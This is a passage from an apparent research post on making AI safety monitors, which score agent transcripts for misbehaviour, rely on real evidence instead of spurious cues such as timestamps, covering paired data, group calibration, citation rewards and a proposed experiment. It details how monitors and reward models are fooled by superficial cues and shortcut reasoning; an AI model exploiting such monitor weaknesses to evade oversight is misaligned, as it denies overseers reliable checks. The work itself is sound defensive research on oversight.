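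Pairing also depends on knowing the cue, and reading the data isn't a reliable way to find it. In an early version of Xu's test, the leaked value was larger or later than the user's own in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. Two language models had approved all 40 scenarios, but a count revealed the pattern. The monitors had been using it. When they could see the user's true value, their apparent accuracy was 90%, and it fell to 68.2% once the pattern was gone.

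Developers could run a similar check before training by fitting a small classifier to features that shouldn't matter, such as length, formatting and the agent's name, and seeing whether it beats chance. If it does, the features it uses are candidates for pairing.

### Calibration within groups

Developers can also look for cues they can't name. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that scores some patients 0.9 for an illness. If 85% of those patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the score probably depends on something that varies between hospitals and has no stable link to the illness.

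The same thing can happen in the timestamp example. Suppose the training set combines two sources of equal size, and the timestamp matches the label 95% of the time in one and 85% in the other. A score of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated on the combined data but wrong by 0.05 in each source. About 140 timestamped transcripts from each source would usually be enough to detect the difference between them.

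Wald and colleagues prove that a linear classifier must give superficial cues no weight if it is calibrated in more than twice as many groups as there are cues, provided the features follow normal distributions and the groups differ enough. Language models aren't linear, and nobody knows how many cues a set of transcripts contains, so the theorem is only a reason to think calibration across groups might help monitors. Calibration alone isn't enough, because a constant score can be calibrated in every group. Wald and colleagues therefore add a penalty for miscalibration in each group to the ordinary training loss.

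Their experiments support the idea. They trained 300 image classifiers on handwritten digits whose colour predicted the label, then tested them with that relation reversed. Classifiers with a lower average ECE in the training groups did better on the reversed test (correlation −0.92). On tissue images from a hospital the model hadn't seen, ordinary recalibration on pooled data raised accuracy from 66.7% to 71.2%, and the group penalty raised it to 75.8%. Results varied a lot across the four runs behind each figure. On toxic comments, ordinary recalibration raised accuracy from 63.7% to 77.0% and the group penalty raised it to 80.4%, so most of the gain came from ordinary recalibration.

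For a monitor, the groups could be different agents, kinds of task or source datasets. They need similar rates of misbehaviour, or the check has to correct for the difference, because a change in base rate also disrupts calibration. The check also misses any cue that is equally strong in every group. If one program generated all the transcripts, its quirks will probably appear in every group.

### Rewards for cited evidence

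A reward can also grade the reasons a monitor gives. Yu and Yu (2026) tried this in *Grounding-Aware Judge Reward Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Domain Face Anti-Spoofing*. Their model looks at a photo from a face-recognition camera, writes its reasoning and decides whether the face is real or an attack, such as a printed photo or a mask. They argue that a model rewarded only for a correct verdict gets the same reward whether it reasoned soundly or used a lucky shortcut, such as treating any glare as a sign of an attack.

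After supervised training, they used GRPO with two versions of the reward. One gave credit for the right verdict and format. The other added a score from a larger model, which checked whether the reasoning described things actually present in the photo, followed logically and used correct knowledge of attacks. The table shows the average of the error rates on real faces and on attacks:

| Training | Familiar photos | LCC-FASD (new) | MSU-MFSD (new) |
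|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.033 | 0.288 | 0.431 |
| With verdict and format reward | 0.033 | 0.270 | 0.429 |
| With evidence reward added | 0.035 | 0.273 | 0.409 |

The evidence reward helped on only one of the two new datasets. On that dataset, three runs with the reward scored 0.409, 0.404 and 0.427 (lower is better), and the worst of them was almost the same as the single run without it. Raising the reward's weight from 0.4 to 0.5 gave 0.435, which is worse than supervised training alone. Yu and Yu also chose the best of several settings by comparing them on the same test sets. The improvement is encouraging, but it is small and partly due to luck.

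A judge that reads reasoning may also reward reasoning that only sounds convincing. Zhang and colleagues gave reward models a mix of honest and shortcut answers. Among the answers the models accepted, the share that were correct exceeded the share with honest reasoning by 9.4 percentage points on mathematics and 7.2 on code.

Transcripts allow a more reliable check than photos do. A monitor can cite the action it flags as misbehaviour, and a program can confirm that the action is in the transcript. In generated data like StepGuard's, the program can also compare the cited action with the unsafe action in the generator's plan. To test whether the cited action influenced the suspicion score, the developer could remove it and have the monitor score the transcript again. If the score hardly changes, the monitor was probably relying on something else.

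The credit for a citation should be a fixed bonus. If the credit grows with the suspicion score, it changes which score maximizes expected reward, as a ranking bonus does. For a monitor that always cites the deletion, a credit of 0.2 times the score would raise that reward-maximizing score under Brier from 0.30 to 0.33.

Some monitors fail to use evidence because their instructions don't specify what to look for. In another of Xu's tests, the leaked value was plainly of the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every case, but seven models averaged only 58.9%. Asking the models, in one added sentence, whether the value suited the request raised their average to 83.8%. The added sentence didn't help when the transcript contained no evidence. In those cases, the monitors needed a second run of the same request with the other user's data changed.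 Accuracy rose from about 50% to 90% when they had that run and an explicit rule for comparing the two. Asking them to imagine the second run didn't improve accuracy.

### An experiment that would separate reward from cue

Existing experiments vary the cue or the reward, but none trains monitors with different rewards on cues of known strength. A direct test could use generated transcripts with known labels and a program that adds a harmless cue, such as a timestamp. It would train monitors on every combination of four rewards (binary correctness, Brier, clipped log-loss and thresholded) and five cue strengths (50%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%). Five runs of each combination would make 100 training runs, which is feasible with a small model.

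All the monitors would write a verdict and a suspicion score, and none of the runs would use group standardisation, because it would distort the proper scores. A monitor trained with an ordinary supervised log-loss would be a useful addition. The program would also hide the deciding action in a third of the transcripts. When the cue matches the label only half the time, these transcripts measure guessing, and the right score for them is 0.5. When the cue matches more often, they show how heavily the monitor relies on it in the absence of other evidence.

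The researchers would test each transcript with and without the timestamp, and mainly measure how much the suspicion score changes between the two copies. Based on the earlier example, when the evidence is visible and the cue strength is 90%, the score should change by 0.8 for a calibrated monitor that uses only the timestamp, by about 0.2 for one that combines it with the evidence, and by zero for one that uses only the evidence. The researchers would also measure Brier loss, AUROC and the share of cases sent for review when the timestamp cue works as it did in training, when it is uninformative, and when it is reversed.

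If the change is near 0.8 under every reward, the choice of reward hardly matters for cues, and developers should put their effort into the data. If it is near 0.2 under Brier and log-loss but much larger under binary correctness, proper scores help a monitor find the evidence. The opposite result is also possible, because under binary correctness a monitor that has found the evidence gains nothing by keeping the cue. When the cue is right 100% of the time, the rewards should produce similar results, since a monitor that follows the cue already earns the highest possible reward under all four.

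The researchers could then repeat the 90% runs with paired transcripts, group calibration and rewards for citations. They could also add a second cue that the pairs don't cover, such as the order in which the agent lists files, to test whether each remedy makes the monitor use the evidence or only removes the one cue its developers had found.
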